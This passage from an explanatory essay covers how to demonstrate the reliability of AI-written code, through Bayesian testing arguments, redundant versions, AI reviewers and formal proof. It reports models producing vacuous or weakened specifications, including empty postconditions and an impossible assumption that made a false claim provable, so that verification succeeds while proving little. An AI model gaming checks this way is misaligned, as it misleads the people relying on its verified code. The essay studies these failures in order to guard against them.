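The worst prior depends on the probability being estimated. In the example with 1,000 clean demands, the prior that minimizes the chance of another 1,000 clean demands implies that the program is now 94.9% likely to be perfect. That figure is not a cautious estimate of the probability of perfection, because a faulty program might fail only once in a trillion demands, and the test would then barely raise the probability above 90%.

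Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe conservatism as "relative, not absolute" for this reason. They also solve the general problem of predicting clean demands. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and states the probability that p lies in each. In the worst prior, all the probability of an interval sits at a single point. After k clean demands, there is a critical value p* that determines where these points are:

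- for intervals below p*, at the upper end
- for intervals above p*, at the lower end
- for the interval containing p*, at p* itself.

The probability thus lies as close to p* as the stated beliefs allow. A program with that failure probability is good enough to have had a fair chance of passing the test, and bad enough to be likely to fail later. The worst-case chance of m more clean demands is

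(1 − p*)ᵐ × (m + k)/k,

and p* is the value at which this matches the result of the ordinary Bayesian update. When m equals k, the formula gives 2(1 − p*)ᵏ, which is the 2q of the simple example.

Salako and Muhammad applied this to the reactor test that Littlewood and Wright studied. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be clean. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to p being below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior that agrees with these three probabilities requires 46,861 clean demands for the same confidence, about ten times as many. The uniform prior needs about 42,000 fewer tests because of the rest of its shape, for which the assessor may have had no evidence.

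With a uniform prior, the same 4,602 demands also justify about 90% confidence that the next 500 will be clean, or 82% that the next 1,000 will be. The two claims have different worst priors. Under those priors, the first claim requires 49,322 clean demands and the second requires 51,882.

A single failure can invalidate the whole argument because it proves that the program is not perfect. If the assessor had no other beliefs about p, nothing then rules out a failure probability close to 1, and the worst-case chance of future success is zero, however many demands the program later handles correctly. To recover from a failure, the assessor needs a justified belief that a faulty program would probably still be reliable. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as realistic, since engineers who see a supposedly faultless system fail usually take it out of service and investigate.

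### Demands that are not independent

These calculations assume that the result of each demand is independent of the others. But a car may stay in the same difficult conditions for thousands of control cycles, or one failure may corrupt a program's memory and cause more failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

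Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), uses a model with two unknowns, the usual failure probability p and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The correlation between neighboring demands is (λ − p)/(1 − p). Demands are independent if λ equals p, and failures cluster if λ is larger.

In one example, a program handles 100,000 demands without a failure. An assessor who is certain that the demands are independent can claim with 99% confidence that p is at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor gives positive correlation a prior probability of 0.35%, the limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

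The increase comes from an extreme case, in which λ is 1 and the program either handles every demand correctly or fails on every one. If p is 0.1, the program has a 90% chance of passing a test of any length, so more testing can't rule this case out. The problem can arise even if no real program behaves this way, because a test generator that produces only easy inputs, or an oracle that overlooks failures, would yield the same unbroken run of successes.

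More clean tests can reduce the assessor's confidence. Suppose an assessor starts 75% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁵, gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%, and wants to show that p is at most 10⁻⁴. In the worst case, confidence in the claim rises to 98.7% after 100,000 clean demands but falls to about 1% after a million. A program that fails once in 100,000 demands would pass the longer test only 0.005% of the time, so a flaw in the testing becomes the more likely explanation for the clean result.

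This collapse would not occur if the 75% referred to a program with no faults at all, because a perfect program would also pass a million demands. Confidence would then climb toward 99.5% and stay there. A few isolated failures can also help in this model, because they rule out a program that either always works or always fails. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then eventually approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of failure-free demands required.

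This makes it worth spending part of a testing budget on checking the tests themselves. An assessor who plants known faults in copies of a program and confirms that the tests catch them has some reason to lower the 0.35%, but running another million demands with no detected failures would not justify lowering it.

### What could justify a prior for AI-written code

The record of a program's author is an obvious source of earlier evidence. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) models a development process as a source of programs, some unknown share of which are perfect. In its simplest example, a faulty program fails once in 1,000 demands. The assessor starts out 95% confident that at least 90% of the programs are perfect, and 90% confident that at least 99% are.

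| Earlier programs, all without failures | Clean demands on each | Doubt that at least 90% are perfect |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

Testing each program for longer barely helps here, because 10,000 demands would already expose nearly every faulty one. Testing more programs helps much more. If 90% of programs are perfect, ten in a row will all be perfect 35% of the time, but fifty in a row only 0.5% of the time.

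Zhao and colleagues thought it unlikely that many earlier products would be available. AI-written code has an advantage here because a coding agent, unlike a human team, can write hundreds of similar programs under constant conditions, using the same model, prompt and tools.

However, nobody can directly observe that a program is perfect. In the same example, if faulty programs fail only once in a million demands, ten programs with 10,000 clean demands each reduce the doubt only from 5% to 4.96%. Agent B's faulty controllers each fail about once in 10,000 hours, so it could produce hundreds of programs that pass a ten-hour test. In a more general version of the model, with few prior beliefs, the doubt rises from 5% to 5.7% after ten clean records, because the records are also evidence for a process whose programs are very reliable but imperfect.

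The record must also come from similar work. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects. An agent's success with file converters may be weak evidence that it can write reliable braking controllers, and the record must start again when the model is replaced. Programs by the same agent may also contain errors from the same misunderstanding. If the tests don't cover it, a hundred clean records provide little more evidence than one.

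For larger programs, current evidence doesn't support a belief in perfection close to 90%. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, about half of the programs passed all the hidden tests after 20 changes. Some of those tests were faulty, but the programs that passed may contain faults the tests missed. An assessor who knew only this could hardly justify an initial belief above about 50%. A short program with a simple job might justify a higher one.

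Strigini and Povyakalo suggest another method, which combines an estimate of the number of faults with the share that checking removes. Suppose a 10,000-line controller starts with ten faults, and checking has an independent 99% chance of catching each one. The chance that none remains is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. To show with 95% confidence that the checks catch at least 99% of faults, they would have to catch all of 299 representative faults. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, especially if the same model writes the code and the checks, since both can contain the same error.

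A proof offers a stronger basis for belief, because a computer can check it regardless of who wrote the code. The assessor still has to allow for a faulty checker or a specification that omits something important. If these have probabilities of 1% and 9%, the chance that either has occurred is at most 10%, so the assessor can believe with at least 90% probability that the program has no relevant faults. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that if a proof is wrong, the program's failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. Tests are therefore still useful in case one of these problems has occurred.

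Reused components can provide evidence from years of service. IEC 61508 includes an informative annex on the number of clean demands or hours needed to qualify existing software, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. If an agent builds a controller from such components, their service records are evidence only for the kinds of inputs they have already handled. The code that connects them is new, and it can pass even a perfect component a speed in miles per hour when the component expects kilometers per hour.

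Evidence about how people develop software is harder to apply to AI-written code. A figure such as one fault per thousand lines comes from human teams, whose mistakes, reviews and habits may differ from an agent's. Even for human teams, Strigini and Povyakalo see no scientific basis for inferring a particular failure rate from a set of good practices. An assessor of AI-written code can still use evidence about the program itself, such as its size, any proof of its correctness and its components' service records, but needs new data for anything that depends on the author.

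Zhao and colleagues' model bases a claim of probable perfection on seven numbers. They propose that a developer give the regulator all seven so that the two can argue about each one. For AI-written code, the hardest number to defend may be the share of the agent's imperfect programs that would pass the tests, because the tests cannot distinguish those programs from perfect ones.

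## Redundant programs and reviewers

A second program can protect a system against faults that nobody found in the first. Suppose two programs each fail on one demand in 10,000, and the system fails only if both do. If their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in 100 million. Testers can demonstrate the rate for each program with about 30,000 demands without a failure, whereas demonstrating the system's rate directly takes about 300 million.

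In *N-version programming*, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all. With two versions, the system can switch to a safe state when they disagree, and with three it can take a majority vote and keep running. The method stayed rare because writing everything several times was expensive, but coding agents can now produce extra versions cheaply. Multiplying the failure probabilities is still valid only if the versions fail independently.

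### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of this assumption. Airbus was already using a pair of programs to control flaps, and the Swedish railways were using another pair for signals.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two universities wrote the same program without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It produces 241 outputs. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any output differed from that of a trusted 28th program.

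The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if the versions failed independently. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Different students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, though an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. The same faults appeared at different universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

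The published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions fails on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single version. Voting still reduces failures by a factor of 19, but the majority fails about 34 times as often as it would if the versions failed independently.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed a casual process, that 200 tests were too few, and that such a small program left little room for diversity. In their own experiment at UCLA, identical faults were rare.

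Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the students had done their own testing. They also pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't measure independence, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. On diversity, they noted that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, while their own described only the required results.

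Their best evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 program versions from four universities, which used a development method close to UCLA's. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it. Nobody had shown that a stricter process makes failures independent. However, the experiments used small programs written by students, so their results couldn't be used to determine how strongly failures would be correlated in industrial software.

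### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

Programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models this mathematically. In the model, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. A version's overall failure probability p is the average of θ over the operational profile, written E[θ].

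On any one input, two separately written versions both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

because the variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². A variance is never negative, so joint failures are at least as common as independence predicts. The two figures match only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose each version fails half the time on the same 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Then p is 0.5%, and if failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be 0.005² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The true probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 2.5 × 10⁻³, which is 100 times higher. If one version fails, the input must be among the hard 1%, so the other version has a 50% chance of failing too.

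A majority vote among three versions does not improve reliability in this example. On a hard input, the chance that at least two of the three fail is 50%, the same as for one version alone. If each version failed on 60% of hard inputs, voting would reduce reliability. A majority of the three would fail on 64.8% of hard inputs, and a majority of a larger group would fail on even more.

Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. If the versions' difficulty functions are θ₁ and θ₂, with averages p₁ and p₂, the joint failure probability becomes

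p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the versions fail together less often than independence predicts. The benefit of redundancy for AI-written code therefore depends on whether the same inputs tend to be hard for different models.

### Different models, same mistakes

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts at the original specification, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed on a million random inputs, including all 11 from OpenAI's Codex. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

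Most of the faults involved checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages. Of 158 pairs of versions that came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

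Ron and colleagues also tried all 17,296 possible groups of three. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. But the averages exaggerate the benefit because one version failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single versions is 173. Voting protects well against one unusually bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. A program that fails this often has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the entry check would rarely have caught it.

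The experiment used only one specification, which has been public since the 1980s. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models each wrote programs in five languages with three styles of prompt, five programs per combination. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then examined which of the other tests each remaining program failed.

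If two programs fail independently, and one fails three of ten tests while the other fails two, they will share 0.6 failures on average. About 66% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than such a calculation predicts. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, 72% did.

Nogueira and colleagues then compared the gain from majority voting with the gain that independent failures would have produced.

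| Group of five programs | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| All from one model | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All in one language | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% |
| All from one style of prompt | 42% |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 44% |

Using several models clearly helps, but rewording the prompt makes almost no difference. Voting among five programs raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91. These figures may differ for current agents, because most of the models were small or old and the researchers removed problems that were very easy or very hard for AI. But both studies found too many shared failures to justify multiplying failure rates. Pan and colleagues warn of the same problem in teams of agents that run on a single model.

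### A second model as reviewer

Having another AI model review the code is a cheaper form of redundancy. If an agent writes wrong code on 1% of tasks, and the reviewer misses 10% of wrong programs, the system should deliver wrong code on only 0.1% of tasks. But this holds only if the reviewer misses 10% of the wrong programs that this particular agent writes.

Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of the faults that testers plant in correct programs, but half of the agent's wrong programs come from ambiguous requests. In those cases, the reviewer misreads the request in the same way as the agent and approves the program 80% of the time. If it misses 10% of the other wrong programs, its overall miss rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%. If the agent writes wrong code on 1% of tasks, the system therefore delivers wrong code on 0.45% of tasks.

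Measured miss rates can be much higher than 10%. Most models in Cuadron and Gupta's review test accepted over three quarters of the wrong code. The separate testing model in Hamdi and colleagues' experiment still missed some faulty programs.

Adding a reviewer also does little to shorten the demonstration. The reviewer must catch 29 out of 29 of the agent's wrong programs to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 10% of such programs. An agent that fails 1% of the time needs about 2,900 tasks to produce 29 wrong programs. A tester could instead treat the agent and reviewer as one system, but demonstrating the 0.1% limit would then take 2,995 tasks with no wrong programs delivered. In both cases, the tester also needs an oracle more trustworthy than the reviewer to identify the wrong programs.

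### Why tests cannot establish independence

Butler and Finelli explain why testers can't show that a particular set of versions fails independently when the system must be ultra-reliable. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, two or more will fail together about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. But suppose a shared mistake makes the true rate 10⁻⁷ per hour. In 100 years of testing, testers have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they then assume independence, they will underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

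A majority vote among three versions fails whenever two of them do, so the system fails at least as often as any pair fails together. To claim fewer than one failure in a billion hours, testers need evidence that every pair fails together less often than that. Without some other argument about how the failures are related, getting this evidence takes as much testing as showing that a single program meets the same target. If testers could run that many realistic hours in simulation, they could test the voting system directly and would not have to assume independence.

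Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can show that programs that fail fairly often don't fail independently, but they can't confirm independence for programs whose joint failures are too rare to observe.

### Pairing a complex program with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. Their system has two programs, and either can put the equipment into a safe state, for example by shutting down a reactor. One program is complex, with many functions and probably some faults. The other is simple and performs only the essential safety function, so it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail critically however long it runs.

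The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its makers had to show that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000. A much simpler hard-wired system backs it up.

The pair fails only if both programs fail on the same demand. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect simple program fails every time the complex one does. This gives

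P(both fail) ≤ P(complex program fails) × P(simple program is imperfect).

Multiplying is valid here because whether the simple program has a fault doesn't depend on the demand, even though a hard demand makes the complex program more likely to fail. With two ordinary programs, the same hard demand makes both more likely to fail.

Assessors don't know the true values of these probabilities, however, and one mistake can make both estimates too low. For example, both programs may follow the same wrong safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for such common causes:

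P(both fail) ≤ C + P(complex program fails) × P(simple program is imperfect).

| Number | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Probability that the complex program fails on a demand | Random tests that follow the operational profile, with a sound oracle. This is feasible down to about 10⁻⁴. |
| Probability that the simple program is imperfect | A very simple design, a specification that captures the safety requirement, thorough analysis or proof of the code, and tests without a failure. |
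| C, the probability of a common cause | Close study of the safety requirements and of everything the programs share, such as sensors. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value. |

If the complex program fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 10% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. That is within the SIL 4 range for equipment that rarely has to act. Reducing the 10% to 1% lowers the bound only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because C accounts for 10⁻⁵ of it.

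Shared parts can cause accidents. In 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from sensor data. The aircraft's flight controls used diverse software, but this algorithm had no diverse backup.

If testing or analysis reveals a fault in the simple program, developers can no longer claim that it is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby require them to replace the whole program instead of repairing it.

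Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* adapts the method to control software that runs continuously and must meet deadlines. Developers measure how long the complex program takes to run and calculate a worst-case time for the simple one by analyzing its code and hardware. The complex program's failure rate per hour replaces its failure probability per demand.

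By the same arithmetic, pairing a complex braking controller that fails once in ten million hours with a simple one that has a 1% chance of being imperfect would give one failure in a billion hours, if the two had no common causes of failure. Demonstrating the complex controller's rate would still take 30 million hours without a failure, and any shared fault would have to be extremely rare. Having two programs that can each apply the brakes also adds ways for them to be applied by mistake. The method therefore suits reactors, which are safe when shut down, better than cars on a motorway, where unneeded braking can be dangerous.

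A coding agent could write the complex program, since testing can establish the moderate reliability it needs. If the same model also writes the simple program, both programs may implement the safety requirement wrongly in the same way, which increases C. A person or a different model should therefore check the requirement separately. The simple program also needs stronger evidence than tests can provide.

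## Mathematical proof of code

The simple program in Littlewood and Rushby's pair has to be perfect. No number of tests can show that it is, but a proof can, within limits. *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every input the specification allows. It needs a specification precise enough for a computer to process, a program, a proof, and a checker that confirms each step of the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026) requires an AI model to produce the specification, program and proof together, whereas an ordinary coding benchmark requires only the program.

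### Proving a sorting routine

Suppose a company wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers. An obvious specification is that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification's author has to add a requirement about the output's contents, and can easily write one that is too weak.

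| Specification | Wrong output it allows for the input 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|
| In order | An empty list |
| In order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, with every item taken from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| In order, with every value appearing exactly as often as in the input | None |

One way to meet the last specification is to sort everything after the first item, then insert the first item into the result. To prove that inserting a number x into a sorted list keeps it sorted, we consider three cases:

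1. If the list is empty, the result is x alone, which is in order.
2. If x is no larger than the first item, x goes in front. Everything else is at least as large as that first item, so the result is in order.
3. If x is larger than the first item, that item stays in front and the routine inserts x into the rest. If this insertion works, the result is in order, because the front item is no larger than x or anything else in the rest.

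The third case relies on the same claim for a shorter list, so the claim holds for lists of length zero, then one, then two, and so on. No case loses or duplicates an item. Applying the same reasoning to the sorting step completes the proof, which covers every possible list, including those no tester would think to try.

In practice, the author writes such steps in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. This check is mechanical, although finding the steps can take great ingenuity. In tools such as Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in most of the steps, and the programmer mainly supplies conditions, including *postconditions*, which must be true when the program finishes.

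### Why the author's failure rate matters less

A kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof writing one of the best uses of AI models. If a model invents a step that doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

Suppose an agent writes a correct program with probability s, and a check accepts all correct programs but also a share b of wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until the check accepts something, the chance that the accepted program is wrong is

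b(1 − s) / (s + b(1 − s)).

If an agent succeeds on only 5% of attempts and its test suite accepts 10% of wrong programs, 66% of the programs it delivers are wrong. If the check accepts only one wrong program in a million, the figure falls to about one in 50,000. The agent's success rate then mainly affects how many attempts it needs, which is 20 on average.

A customer who has a checked proof of a program therefore doesn't need to know whether the agent that wrote it fails on 1% of its tasks or 95%. In this situation, pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is the right measure.

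The argument requires a specification that the agent can't weaken. Suppose the agent writes its own specification for each attempt, and 90% of these are sound and 10% are empty. It proves that its program meets the specification in 5% of the sound cases and in all of the empty ones, since any program meets an empty specification. So 4.5% of all attempts produce a meaningful proof and 10% produce a worthless one. If the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts a program, the chance that the specification is empty rises from 10% to 69%, because the checker accepts the empty cases far more often.

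### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for finding bugs by fuzzing, so they already had small programs that feed them test inputs.

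Anthropic and Theorem turned these fuzz tests into theorems that cover every input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 entry points, that the program exits normally without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. Böhme's fuzzer ran about 125 million inputs in a day, which is a nine-digit number, while the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

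The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the kernel checks them. The work took a few weeks.

Trying to prove a false theorem can also reveal a bug, because the proof fails at the point where the program behaves incorrectly. Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. These libraries had already been tested for years, so this is good evidence that the method adds something to testing. However, if Claude patched a library, the proof applies only to the patched version.

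Claude failed to prove some of the targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications so that others can try. The 239 entry points are only the successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often Claude would succeed on a new library. The property is also narrow, because an image library that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy it. For one program, the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude proved the stronger property that the code follows the published standard.

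In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used a team of AI agents to prove more specific properties of a single product, the reference code for the encrypted messaging protocol Signal. The proofs cover authentication, the secrecy of the initial handshake, and the protection of other messages after an attacker steals a key. They contain about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the kernel accepted a proof only if it matched the approved version.

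Reviewers can therefore concentrate on one line in 250, but that still leaves 26,000 lines to get right. Ladkin and other specialists gave a figure of one fault per thousand lines for good conventional code. At that rate, the 26,000 lines could contain up to 26 faults. Many would be harmless or would make a true theorem impossible to prove, but a few could result in a false guarantee.

### Success rates on benchmarks

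Models do much worse when they have to produce a specification, a program and a proof without weeks of effort or expert help. On 687 Rust programming-contest problems from the VeriContest benchmark, GPT-5.5 went from the problem description to a verified program in 5.51% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 1.88% with one attempt per problem. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes VCG, a system that divides the work among seven agents, all running on Opus 4.7. VCG succeeded in 535 of 6,870 attempts, or 7.79%. The systems had different budgets for attempts and repairs, so these results don't rank them fairly. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

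At a success rate of 5.51%, an agent would need about 18 attempts per program if every problem were equally hard. But it would probably fail some problems every time, as in the repeated runs on coding tasks, and no checker can help with those.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) uses 242 real software issues from SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 passed about 50% of them when it also had to write its own specification, roughly ten percentage points fewer than without that step. In the benchmark's "verified end-to-end" setting, it passed 48% to 50% with three of the four verification systems but only 12.4% with the other. An audit of five properties accepted 31% to 49% of the specifications it wrote, which suggests that finding a proof was often easier for the model than writing the right specification.

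### Empty and mistaken specifications

Vempaty and colleagues also found that successful verification can establish very little. They used Opus 4.7 and the Dafny verifier to reproduce an earlier method of generating verified code on the short exercises in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so their specifications did not describe the result. For these programs, Dafny had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would eventually stop.

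The prompt was partly responsible, since its worked example also lacked a postcondition. On a harder set of problems, about 89% of accepted programs still lacked one. A verification rate near 100% can therefore be almost worthless as evidence that code is correct, though these figures don't show how often a well-instructed model would leave the specification empty.

VCG rejects such programs automatically. Each program must have at least one postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 can still pass verification. The percentages are approximate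 because hidden tests can be wrong or incomplete.

A specification can also contain an assumption that is never true. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an AI model that had to formalize a deliberately false statement, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Similarly, any braking code would satisfy a specification that began "if the wheel speed is both above 10 and below 5".

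Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, but much of their evidence comes from other researchers. In one study, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications for Verus. Using a second model to review the specification therefore has the same weakness as using one to review the code.

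The opposite mistake is to prove something about a simplified copy of the program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps several computers in agreement. Claude essentially returned the description from the paper that introduced the underlying algorithm. That description passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the real system.

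### What remains outside the proof

Proofs about machine code avoid the danger of a simplified copy, because they cover the instructions that the processor runs. They also remove the need to trust the compiler, as Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. But each proof applies to only one type of processor. Anthropic's proofs are for RISC-V, while x86 is much more widely used. They would not cover a compiler bug that affects only the x86 version of a library. Leip announced a proof for a complete x86 program running under Linux about a week after Anthropic's.

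Software often combines proved and unproved parts, and the bugs described here were in the unproved parts. The blog kirancodes.me examines lean-zip, a program for compressed files whose developers proved that decompressing a file recovers the original. The part that opens ZIP archives had no proofs. It read a size from the file and reserved that much memory without checking the number, which an attacker could have set. Researchers who tested the CompCert compiler in 2011 found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization stages.

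Lean-zip also depended on code with a bug in it: Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The bug could make a program write past the end of its memory. Engineers call everything that a proof takes for granted the *trusted computing base*. It includes the checker, any supporting code that the proof doesn't cover, and the description of the hardware. An Ethereum Foundation post about SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, describes gaps that came to light only after the system was formally verified.

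Anthropic's theorems assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, no libraries loaded while it runs, and a processor that behaves as described. A timing conflict between two threads or a faulty memory chip could still cause a crash.

### Adding up the doubts

A proved program can have a dangerous fault only if the specification is mistaken, some property outside the proof fails, the hardware or supporting code differs from its description, or the checker accepted a false proof. The probability that at least one of these has happened is no more than the sum of their probabilities, even if they are related:

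P(dangerous fault) ≤ P(specification) + P(unproved property) + P(environment) + P(checker).

For a proved braking controller, an assessor might use the following figures, which are purely illustrative.

| Source of doubt | Probability | What testing can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The specification omits or misstates a safety requirement | 5% | An estimate of how often similar specifications are wrong, from an expert audit of a random sample |
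| A property outside the proof fails, such as meeting deadlines | 3% | A limit on how often this happens, from ordinary tests of the finished program |
| The hardware or supporting code differs from its description | 1% | A comparison of the description with the real system on random inputs |
| The checker accepted a false proof | 0.1% | Very little, though a separately written checker can recheck the proof |

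The total is 9.1%. Replacing the checker with a perfect one would lower it only to 9.0%, while halving the doubt about the specification would lower it to 6.6%.

If experts audit 299 randomly chosen specifications from the same process and find none wrong, the usual 1% limit applies. That limit is for the average specification, though, and the controller's may be harder to write than most. At the acceptance rates in *SWE-Proof*, the first row for an unreviewed specification would be at least 50% instead of 5%.

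Testers can also check an individual specification by running it. *AuXSpec* (2026) has a model write each postcondition in an executable form that can be applied to examples. A sound postcondition should accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. In the sorting example, every incomplete version in the table would wrongly accept the output 1, 1, 1 for the input 3, 1, 2, so this one test would expose them all. In a trial on 30 problems, Claude Opus 5 produced a working set of components for every problem, at a cost of $0.73 each.

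Comparing a formal description with the real system can also take little effort. The Anthropic project included an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. To check that description, the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases. The comparison measures how often the two interpreters disagree on random programs. It can't exclude a rare disagreement that matters, so an assessor still needs judgment to turn the result into a probability.

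Checker faults are the hardest to estimate, because ordinary proofs may never trigger them. An agent that submits millions of attempts might trigger one, and its false proof would then look like a success. The same fault could affect every program the checker had approved.

The 9.1% is the probability that a dangerous fault exists, not a failure rate, so it can't be compared directly with the target of one failure in a billion hours. But it does reduce the testing needed to meet that target. By the earlier worst-case calculation, lowering the doubt from 10% to 1% cuts the required failure-free running time from 39 million hours to 3.7 million.

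### Where proof is affordable

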